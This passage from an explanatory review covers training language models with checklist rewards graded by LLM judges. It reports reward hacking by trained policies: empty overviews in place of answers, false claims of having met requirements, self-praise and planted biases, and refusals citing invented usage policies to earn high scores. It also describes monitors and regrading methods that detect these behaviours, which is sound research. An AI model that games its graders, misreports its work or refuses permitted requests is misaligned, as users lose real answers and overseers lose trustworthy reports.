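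| Source of the checklist | 20-billion judge | 120-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Training with rewards from the programs gave a score of 87.2, which was 3.2 points higher than training with the larger judge and DeepSeek-R1's lists. Replacing the generated lists with the true constraints recovered 2.6 of those points, leaving only 0.6 attributable to the judge's mistakes. In this setting, better checklists would have helped more than a better judge. The judge still has to be good enough, though. When the starting model judged DeepSeek-R1's items itself, its IFEval score after training was 73.8, no better than before.

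Judge quality mattered more in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the reasoning judge QwQ-32B with the larger but non-reasoning Qwen2.5-72B cut the IFEval result from 84.5 to 76.9. Their judge had to give one verdict covering all the soft requirements, which probably made step-by-step reasoning more valuable.

These experiments make it unlikely that checklist gains are mainly an illusion, but they have two limits. Dash and colleagues trained on the same 25 types of constraint that the test contains and reported the best result from several learning rates for each setting, so other developers should expect smaller gains. More importantly, this kind of test works only for requirements that code can check. A program can catch a judge that miscounts bullet points, but not one that scores a certain tone higher than users would, so some of the gain on soft requirements could still come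 from pleasing judges.

### Why DPO is a milder test

Good results after one round of DPO are weak evidence about this risk in long online training. In the DPO study, the judge graded 260,000 replies, all from the starting model, so the trained model had no chance to build on a trick that had worked. Online training gives the model many chances to do so, because the judge keeps grading its new replies. Peng and colleagues' judge graded more than 100,000 of these in the first 200 steps. The DPO researchers left online training with checklists to future work.

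### Results from 2026

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 prompts with expert checklists. Each checklist has 10 to 40 items, far more than in the earlier studies. GPT-5-mini judged which items each reply met, and the reward was the share met. On prompts kept out of training, the model's average share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger scored 73.9% without the checklist training.

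The results carried over to other tests. AdvancedIF rose from 28.2 to 36.6 and MultiChallenge from 41.1 to 51.2. The largest gain, from 23.6 to 45.7, was on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model still obeys instructions from earlier in a conversation, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suspect that tracking 20 requirements in one prompt takes the same skill as tracking them over several turns. AdvancedIF counts only complete success, so its result also shows that training with partial credit can improve complete success. Partial credit did worse than an all-or-nothing reward in Meta's comparison, but Meta started with a much stronger model.

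These results call for caution because they come from a single training run and language models graded all three tests. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge, which supplies expert checklists, including those in AdvancedIF. The benchmark is therefore less independent than it looks, even though different people wrote the two sets of checklists. Their 8.4-point gain exceeds Meta's 6.7, and they suggest that models may learn more from expert checklists than from generated ones. But they concede that the starting models and methods differ too much for a controlled comparison.

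In the same paper, GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, was trained as an agent on simulated customer-support work with checklist rewards. Its score rose from 68.7 to 76.1 on a test of retail customer service and from 18.8 to 25.6 on a set of long tasks with unfamiliar tools. Scores on such tests depend largely on what the agent did rather than on how well its reply reads, so these gains are also hard to attribute to pleasing a judge.

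*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, which used the 402 single-message prompts from AdvancedIF and held back a fifth for testing. After training, 30 of the 81 test replies met every checklist item, up from 21. Scores on eight of the nine instruction types in IFEval stayed level or improved, by at most 4.5 points. The replies became a third shorter, so padding does not explain the higher scores. The average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined, which suggests that a model soon learns what it can from such a small set.

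Cook and colleagues report that checklists with their variance weighting beat overall reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0, the opposite of the DPO study, where Skywork won. The two studies used different starting models and training methods, so their results need not conflict. Cook and colleagues also used the checklists without training. Letting a model revise its reply after seeing its own item-by-item evaluation worked better than asking it to correct itself freely.

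### Do people notice the difference?

The three studies from 2025 evaluated their trained models only with programs and language models. People wrote many of the checklists, and they labeled data for Meta's judge, but nobody asked them to compare a model's replies before and after training. For soft requirements, that comparison would be the most direct way to tell whether training improved the replies or only made judges prefer them.

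Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, did ask people, though about a different kind of checklist. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories, using general criteria such as plot coherence and character development instead of items specific to each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model compared pairs of stories on each criterion, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps.

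Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, with the order randomized. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38% of the pairs, so the difference was usually clear to readers. Training on a language model's judgments based on written criteria can therefore produce improvements that people recognize, even in something as subjective as fiction.

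It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary checklist rewards. Motwani and colleagues also trained a model on a fixed list of criteria with absolute scores, which is closer to the methods above, but they did not show its stories to the annotators. When GPT-5.2 compared each trained model's stories with the starting model's, it preferred those from the full method 73.9% of the time, close to the human figure, and those from the fixed list only 57.5% of the time.

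## How do models earn credit without doing the task?

Developers who train on checklists have seen models earn undeserved credit mainly by describing an answer without giving it, or by claiming to have followed instructions that they broke. If the judge accepts such replies, training makes them more common.

### Overviews in place of answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that in initial experiments, training sometimes led the model to write a high-level overview of a reply instead of the reply the user wanted. An overview can score well because it mentions everything the checklist covers. For the question about dyspraxia in the fire service, a list of headings such as "planning" and "communication under pressure" would be concise, orderly and free of irrelevant information, and it would cover several effects. It should fail only the item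 that requires an explanation, and a lenient judge might pass that too.

The paper used only DPO for training, so the model probably learned the habit from its own earlier replies, among which the judge had scored overviews highly.

The researchers added the fixed item about directness and tone to every checklist because of this problem. They followed Sun and colleagues, who ran into a similar problem in 2023 with a reward model that takes written instructions and added three fixed instructions to it.

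The fixed item lowers an overview's score, but an overview can still outscore a real answer. The dyspraxia checklist has 420 points without the fixed item and 520 with it. Suppose the judge passes an overview on all five original items, and a real answer misses only the item on concision, worth 75 points. The overview wins by 1 to 0.82 without the fixed item but loses by 0.81 to 0.86 with it. If the real answer also covers only one effect of dyspraxia, its score with the fixed item drops to 0.70 and the overview wins again. The paper describes the problem briefly and doesn't report how often it occurs. Its main experiments all include the fixed item, so they don't show how much it helped.

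Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a similar trick in online training on science questions. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on answers from a larger model that had seen the checklists, then trained it with GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter judge. When asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, the trained model wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" but gave neither the example nor the explanation, and the judge awarded it 30 out of 30 points.

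By step 896, 42.6% of the replies had at least five bullet points that opened with a command such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of those could be proper advice, so Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the replies, requiring evidence that they contained the requested content. The mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362.

### Claims of compliance

In Meta's early experiments with instruction following, the policy added remarks to its replies such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" He and colleagues used two remedies. They trained their judge on expert verdicts, and they added two items to every checklist:

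- Is the reply clean, without strange artifacts such as very wordy self-evaluation?
- Is the reply complete, with a last sentence that doesn't break off?

Under Meta's all-or-nothing reward, a reply that fails either added item earns nothing. The same judge grades the added items, so they work only if it can still detect self-evaluation in replies that it wrongly passes on the task. This is plausible because spotting a paragraph of self-praise is easier than checking a dozen requirements.

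He and colleagues conclude that the added items fully solved the problem in their experiments. The published evidence is one pair of replies for each remedy.

The two responses compared for the added items answer a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the items, the policy followed most jokes with a note on the requirements they met. It then assured the teacher that about half the jokes involved fruit or vegetables, when four of the five did, and began rewriting the whole set. With the items, the policy wrote only five jokes, all involving fruit or vegetables. This response made no false assurance, but it was no closer to the mix the teacher had asked for.

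The pair for the trained judge shows the same pattern. The request is for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. After training with the untrained judge, the policy wrote an invitation with 14, stated that it had used five, and started the invitation four more times. After training with the trained judge, it wrote a single clean invitation, but with 10 exclamation points. It also capitalized "dragons" in the first paragraph, the one exception to the request's capitalization rule.

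These examples show that the behavior occurred and that each remedy could remove it from a reply, but not how often it occurred, how much undeserved reward it earned, or whether instruction following improved once it stopped. Some of the rewriting may also have been a model's clumsy attempt to get the count right by checking its work inside the reply. If each comparison changed only one remedy, neither seems to have been enough alone, because the commentary remained despite the trained judge in one case and despite the added items in the other. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues still counted Meta's observations among the early signs of a problem that nobody had studied systematically.

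Wang and colleagues also measured this trick. In another run, they told the larger model to maximize its checklist score when it wrote the example answers, but never to mention the checklist. After 600 steps of GRPO, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the smaller model's replies. One flagged reply, to a request to derive a formula in statistical physics, stated that it contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave only 0.648 to a differently trained model that wrote out actual formulas for the same request.

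The researchers then had the judge regrade the flagged replies, with instructions to ignore mere claims and to quote supporting text for every content item it passed, and a script checked the quotations. The average score over all replies, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions rather than the script. So the judge could recognize most of the empty claims when instructed to look for them. The original prompt had made this harder by putting the whole checklist into one call and having the judge give verdicts without explanations.

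By the time of this regrading, the trick had also made the reward less useful for training. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight replies had received full marks, so the algorithm could not use the checklist score to favor real answers over empty ones in those groups.

Before GRPO, the differently trained model wrote its own answers and was trained toward the next words that the larger model rated likely, rather than copying finished answers. The phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its replies after the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the copied answers contained some claims of compliance, which GRPO then reinforced. Regrading with the stricter prompt lowered this model's average only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the judge regraded only flagged replies, so the small drop doesn't show that the stricter prompt treats honest replies fairly.

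At least one developer of a released model prepared for false claims of compliance. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on instructions with checking programs, a judge and a "hack-check layer" that looks for such claims. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 compares its own replies with each other, using criteria that include a fixed set meant to eliminate reward hacking. The report calls false claims of compliance a potential behavior and gives no rate for them in its account of the instruction training. This is evidence that the developers thought the risk worth a safeguard, but not that the safeguard worked.

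False claims can be harder to catch when an agent reports on work it has done elsewhere, because the judge can't find the evidence in the report. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents a judge called Sauron that checks an agent's claims against the record of its actions and the final state of its files and tools. In a test with planted failures, including simulated reward hacking, Sauron caught 97% of the failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound cases.

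### A bias planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, an experiment that avoids this difficulty by adding a known bias to the reward:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge grades the reply against its checklist and gives it a clean score between 0 and 1. Another looks for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and sets the bonus to 1 if the reply has it and to 0 if not. The policy is trained on the sum, so a mediocre reply with a clean score of 0.6 that includes self-praise beats a reply with a clean score of 0.9 that doesn't. The researchers record the two parts separately so they can see which one is rising.

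They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. Each run had one of four biases:

- **Wording:** a favored word or phrase, such as "empower" or "feel free"
- **Tone:** a warm or polite closing
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the reply is good or meets the user's needs
- **Format:** a rigid three-part structure

They tried each bias on the instruction-following data of Peng and colleagues and on medical conversations from HealthBench, which makes eight runs.

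"Clean" means only that the score contains no bonus. The clean judge can have its own biases, which the policy could also exploit. To check the judge, two of the researchers graded replies from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, so the judge's scores can track large changes in quality but not small ones.

### When does hacking begin?

The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first training step that meets two conditions:

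1. The average training reward exceeds the average clean score by a set amount (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12).
2. The planted feature appears in a set share (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%) of the replies with a training reward of at least 0.99.

They smoothed both measures over five steps and calculated the onset for all 12 threshold combinations. They used the most common result as the official onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

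Neither condition requires the clean score to fall. The bonus is the only difference between the two rewards, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of the replies earned it. The second condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because a reply with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach 0.99. The onset therefore marks when the trick becomes common. The evidence of harm is in the training curves for the runs with hacking, where the training reward kept climbing while the clean score leveled off or dropped.

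Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Data and bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical, wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Hacking began after step 300 in half of these cases, so a developer who checked at step 200 and found none could still have encountered it later in the run.

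The odds ratio divides the odds that a good reply has the feature by the odds that a bad reply has it. It uses replies from the first 60 steps, before hacking began, and a reply counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good replies as in bad ones.

Models generally learned biases with higher odds ratios sooner. The researchers explain that training on the real task makes good replies more likely, along with any features they happen to have. It doesn't do the same for a feature that mostly appears in bad replies, so the policy has to find that feature through more exploration. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the biases learned early were roughly neutral and those learned late were associated with worse replies.

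This pattern is based on six runs, and the ratios are unstable. For the format bias, the ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Some of the delays could also occur because a feature is rare at the start. GRPO can reward a trick only after the policy has tried it, and if one reply in 1,000 contains self-praise, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 replies contain any. The researchers attribute the lack of hacking in two runs to rarity. One of these runs paired the tone bias with the instruction data, and the other paired the format bias with the medical conversations. They think longer training might have produced hacking in those runs too.

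The policy exploited even the smallest bonus, but larger bonuses made hacking start earlier. For the wording bias in medical conversations, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Most tricks spread quickly once hacking had begun. In the medical run with the wording bias, the trick's frequency rose from 20% to 60% within 18 steps. But with the format bias, the trick took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature. It produced the wording every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. Tricks that the policy finds hard to write apparently spread more slowly, though only one run shows this. Difficulty probably wouldn't slow the spread of claims of compliance, since almost any model can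 write them.

### What the trick costs

The researchers then tested the instruction-trained models on IFBench, the code-checked benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, and on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| With wording bias | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| With format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 |
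| With self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 |

All three biased runs left the model worse at following instructions than before training. On IFBench's 300 prompts, the self-praising model passed about 29 fewer than the model trained on the clean score. The clean run gained only about five prompts over the starting model, which could be due to chance.

Self-praise took the longest to appear on the instruction data and did the most damage on IFBench, yet the model that learned it has the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. The researchers suspect that the judge in that test gives higher scores for some of the habits that the bonus rewarded. If so, a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have picked the model that scored worst on code checks. The model's score on a separate writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 3.9, so judge-based tests can also detect the damage.

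On HealthBench, training on the clean score raised the result from 42.8 to 47.4. The result rose only to 44.4 with the wording bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, and it fell to 36.1 with self-praise. A bias can therefore remove most of the benefit of training without lowering the score below its starting point, which is harder to notice than a decline.

Because the researchers planted the biases, CHERRL shows how a policy responds to a biased judge, but not how often judges have such biases or how strong they are. The planted bias is also unusually consistent, since it adds the same amount to almost every reply with the feature. A real judge might reward self-praise on some items and ignore it on others. The experiment also used only one small policy, and a larger one might find tricks sooner or produce difficult ones more easily.

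### Finding hacking in the training logs

A developer in ordinary training has no clean score to compare with the reward, but does have the replies. The CHERRL researchers built an agent that searches them for signs of hacking. It sees each prompt, reply, checklist and training reward, but neither the clean score nor the bonus. It works in roughly five stages:

1. It samples replies from across the whole run.
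2. It compares early replies with late ones and proposes a trick that could explain the change.
3. It measures how common the suspected trick is at several steps.
4. It narrows the search to the stretch where the trick becomes common.
5. It reports an onset with supporting evidence, or raises no alarm if the evidence doesn't hold up.

The agent found hacking in all six runs. When it used the model Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, for the format bias, which spread so gradually that any single onset is somewhat arbitrary. That estimate still fell within the official range.

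General coding agents given the same logs also found hacking in all six runs, but they were less precise about when it began. Claude Code with an Opus model placed the start of the format trick at step 121 instead of 301, and with a Haiku model it placed the start of one case of self-praise at step 158 instead of 460. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

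Simpler monitors, which judged samples from one training step at a time, missed three of the six cases. All three were in the medical conversations, probably because an invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions looks harmless in any single reply. It becomes suspicious only when almost every reply ends that way and early ones did not. Showing the monitors the training reward didn't help. However, they saw only three replies from each of 16 steps, and used about a sixteenth as much text as the agent, so some of the agent's advantage may come from reading more rather than from comparing steps.

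The test also leaves out the two runs without hacking, so it shows that the agent can tell when hacking occurred, but not how often it would report hacking in a run that had none. Because the agent searched finished runs, it could use late replies, where the trick was obvious, to learn what to look for in earlier ones. A developer trying to stop a run in time would not have those late replies.

The agent also did not always name the right trick. It described the tone bias in medical conversations as padding with commentary, and a version using a different Qwen model mistook self-praise for a formatting template. A developer can stop a run or return to an earlier version of the model without knowing the exact trick, but has to know it to repair the checklist. For example, an item against strange formatting would not have discouraged the self-praise. *CARE* (2026) proposes making such repairs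 during training, by rewriting an item that has a loophole or adding one for behavior that no item covers. The items added in the checklist-feedback paper and at Meta are early examples of the second kind of repair, and in both cases people had to notice the trick first.

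## How much credit is false, and does a better judge fix it?

The CHERRL researchers knew which bias to look for because they had planted it. In ordinary training, researchers don't know the bias in advance, so they measure undeserved credit by regrading the replies with better judges. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, did this throughout training. They counted a credit as false when the training judge marked an item as met and the better judges marked it as unmet.

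They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, running each domain once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI. Only the judge differed between the two runs in each domain. Medicine had 12,519 training prompts and science had 19,806, each with its own weighted checklist.

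Every 25 steps, a reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's replies to 300 test prompts in each domain. The panel never supplied the training reward, so its mistakes could not directly affect what the policy learned.

### How accurate were the judges before training?

Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two judges from a longer list. Each candidate graded the untrained policy's replies to 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the panel's majority. Four of the candidates did as follows, in percent of all verdicts:

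| Judge | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science | Wrongly failed, medicine | Wrongly failed, science | Agreed, medicine | Agreed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

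The three figures for each domain add up to 100, apart from rounding, so each error figure is a share of all items. The chance that a judge passes an unmet item is higher. Suppose 30% of the items were met, which is plausible because the panel gave the untrained policy a reward of about 0.25 in medicine and 0.30 in science. GPT-4o-mini would then have passed about 15% of the unmet medical items (10.3 out of 70) and 28% of the unmet science items, compared with 7% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. The survey by Gupta and Joshi defines error rates in this conditional way but repeats the 10.3% and 19.8% unconverted, which makes GPT-4o-mini look more accurate than it was.

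On the same assumption, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked as unmet about 23% of the medical items that were met and 15% of the science items that were met. If all these errors were random, its expected reward would still rise by 0.63 per unit of true success in medicine and 0.57 in science. The rate for Dash and colleagues' judge was also 0.57, and training with that judge produced about three-quarters of the gain from perfect checking on IFEval. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy therefore doesn't explain what happened next.

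### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward can come from real learning, false credit or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look at what has changed since the last checkpoint. An item is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = sum of (w × N × J) ÷ sum of (w × N)

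Here w is the item's weight, N is 1 if the item is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members mark the item as unmet and 0 otherwise. The sums cover every item for every test prompt.

Suppose the training judge newly credits three hotel items: one-sentence reviews (weight 1), the presence of a summary (weight 1), and a summary that captures the key points (weight 2). The panel accepts the first item, splits two to one on the second and unanimously rejects the third. The exploitation rate is 2/4, or 50%. The measure is conservative because the split verdict doesn't count as a false credit.

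| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most new credits were false by the end of training in both domains. The false share of new credits was much lower with the strong judge and did not rise, but it was still substantial.

The rate's level is hard to interpret, because an item can become newly credited without the policy learning anything. The policy writes a fresh reply at each checkpoint, and the judge may make a mistake on one reply but not on the next. For example, suppose 30% of items are met, and the judge passes 15% of unmet items and fails 23% of met ones. If its errors were independent across checkpoints, about 63% of its new credits would be false even if the policy never changed. This is only an illustration, since real errors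 are more persistent and real replies vary more. It also suggests that the rate could rise just because true improvement had slowed, leaving mostly chance changes among the new credits.

In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or almost the end of the run. The two reward curves would not have separated if false credits had merely come and gone. With the strong judge, the curves stayed close together.

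HealthBench, the medical benchmark with items by physicians, showed the same difference. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded replies to 1,000 of its conversations:

| Training judge | Before training | Best checkpoint | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Strong | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

The paper says that the policy trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss calculated from the paper's published scores is 19%. Either way, false credit wasted much of the training, but the policy still finished well above its starting score, with about 60% of the improvement that the strong judge produced.

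Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, this time training Qwen2.5 models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. These models earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Why a modest difference in accuracy mattered so much

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one mathematics experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

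A better judge helps if it makes such triggers rarer or harder to find. On the medical items, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the panel was only 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, yet the runs with GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits. The judges' starting accuracy understated this difference because training concentrated on cases where GPT-4o-mini was too generous.

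Developers can also train judges to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who fine-tuned judges on short strings that had fooled them. This cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Even a judge that applied every item correctly could not penalize faults that the checklist leaves out, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that quality suffered for this reason too.

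### What the judges got wrong

To classify the mistakes behind the false credits, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why the training judge had erred in each of the 53,447 cases from the four runs. GPT-5.4 was given the item, the judge's explanation for passing it and the panel's explanations for rejecting it. The researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them.

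Their cases come from medicine and science, but the same errors are easy to imagine in instruction following. Suppose a shop asks for an email to a customer whose order is late:

| Error | Share of cases | Item | What the email contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | Does the email apologize and give the new delivery date? | An apology, but no date |
| Reading in unstated content | 34.6% | Does the email state why the order is late? | "We are working closely with our supplier" |
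| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | Does the email explain how to cancel? | "You are welcome to cancel at any time" |

In the first example, the judge overlooks the missing date. In the second, it infers that the supplier caused the delay, though that isn't in the email. In the third, it detects the discussion of cancellation but overlooks the missing instructions.

In nearly all the errors on compound items, a judge passed a reply that had only one of two required elements. Only about 3% of all cases involved a reply with fewer examples than the item required. The judges made these mistakes even though their grading prompt included an instruction to pass an item only if the reply met every part.

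Splitting compound items would therefore help, because the judge would have to look for each element. But even if it eliminated every error of this kind, 64% of the false credits would remain. More exact wording might reduce the others. For example, a loose match is less likely to get credit for "Does the email give a link, phone number or address for cancelling?" than for "Does the email explain how to cancel?", although a good email that asks the customer to reply with the word "cancel" might fail the more exact item.

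The mix of errors was nearly the same for weak and strong judges, across domains, and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in how language models check items, rather than blind spots in one model. The similarity could also partly reflect the method, because GPT-5.4 described every case and had itself rejected the item as a panel member. A different model or a person might have sorted these overlapping errors differently.

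The policy produced more and more replies that were nearly right or sounded right. The stable mix also suggests that it did not settle on one obvious trick, such as praising itself in every reply, so a developer searching the logs for a repeated phrase could easily miss the problem.

### Is the panel right?

These results depend on the panel, which consists of language models with weaknesses of their own. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 items in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for met and unmet items:

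| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel matched the experts better than the weak judge did, which supports the finding that the weak judge gave too much credit. But the panel was hardly better than the strong judge. If two judges are about equally accurate, each should be right in roughly half of their disagreements, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that counted as false under GPT-OSS-120B may have been correct. The comparison is rough because the experts graded replies by older GPT-4 models on different checklists, and experts often disagree with one another.

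Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because a false credit requires a unanimous rejection. This is reasonable if the three models make different mistakes, but less so if they make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

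Here k is the number of judges. For nine models from seven families, the average correlation was 0.39 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. Three judges with the same correlation would have 1.7. When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The models were older than those on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel and the task was different, but the result shows why unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears.

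Training can also produce replies that fool the judge used for evaluation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on general instructions with judges that reason before scoring, using overall scores instead of checklists. The models learned to earn high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, the study's reference judge, by refusing requests and citing usage policies they had invented. These scores made the models look excellent, and only reading the replies revealed the problem.

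Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once with each combination of policy, judge and domain, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. That variation can be large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a yes/no judge with ten different random seeds, and training collapsed in five of the runs. The rise under the weak judge is unlikely to be a fluke, because the pattern was similar across both domains and three policy sizes, but the exact rates could easily change with another run.

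### Does this carry over to instruction following?

The three kinds of error have little to do with medicine, and the false claims of compliance at Meta show that policies can exploit judges in instruction following too. But the amount of false credit in instruction following could be quite different.

A judge that is strong on medical items may be weaker on soft requirements. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on single items from instruction-following benchmarks, and it scored 89.6% on the Easy set and 75.9% on the Hard set. It did worst on items about staying in a role, general quality and keeping to the topic. It is often unclear exactly when such items are met, so a policy can earn credit for nearly meeting them.

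Long checklists are probably not the main reason for the false credit. The medical checklists were much longer than most instruction-following ones, and the judges graded each list in one call, which can make judges less accurate. But when Mahmoud and colleagues graded each item separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Instruction following also has an advantage over medical question answering. A medical checklist may require a specific fact that the question never mentions, and the policy may lack that fact or fail to include it. An ordinary instruction's requirements are mostly in the prompt, so the policy can often earn credit by meeting them. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence from coding that hacking succeeds most readily when legitimate reward is scarce. The advantage is smaller for requirements that are stated but hard to meet, such as an exact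 length or a subtle tone.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

The panel could tell a developer when to stop training with a weak judge, but it requires three expensive models to grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behavior resembles its behavior when it can see the checklist. They compute it in four steps:

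1. They add the checklist to the policy's system prompt and have the policy write 10 replies to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each reply when it can see the checklist. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. They calculate the same average for the same reply when the policy sees only the user's prompt.
4. They subtract the average with the checklist from the average without it, and average the differences over all replies.

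gap = average log-probability without the checklist − average log-probability with it

Suppose the tokens in a reply have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the checklist and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, which means the policy assigns each token a probability about 26% lower, on average, when it can't see the checklist. A gap near zero means the policy would write much the same reply either way. If the policy is learning to satisfy the checklist without seeing it, training should move the gap towards zero.

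In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will usually correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. Under the weak judge, the gap then leveled off or widened again while the training reward kept rising, so the training reward alone gave no sign that training should stop.

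Stopping on time had a real but small benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues used the gap to select a checkpoint. Across the three policy sizes, the panel's reward at that checkpoint was at most 0.13 percentage points below its reward at the best checkpoint. At the checkpoint with the highest training reward, it was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. Stopping early saves compute and avoids the later decline, but it doesn't teach the policy what it could have learned from a better judge.

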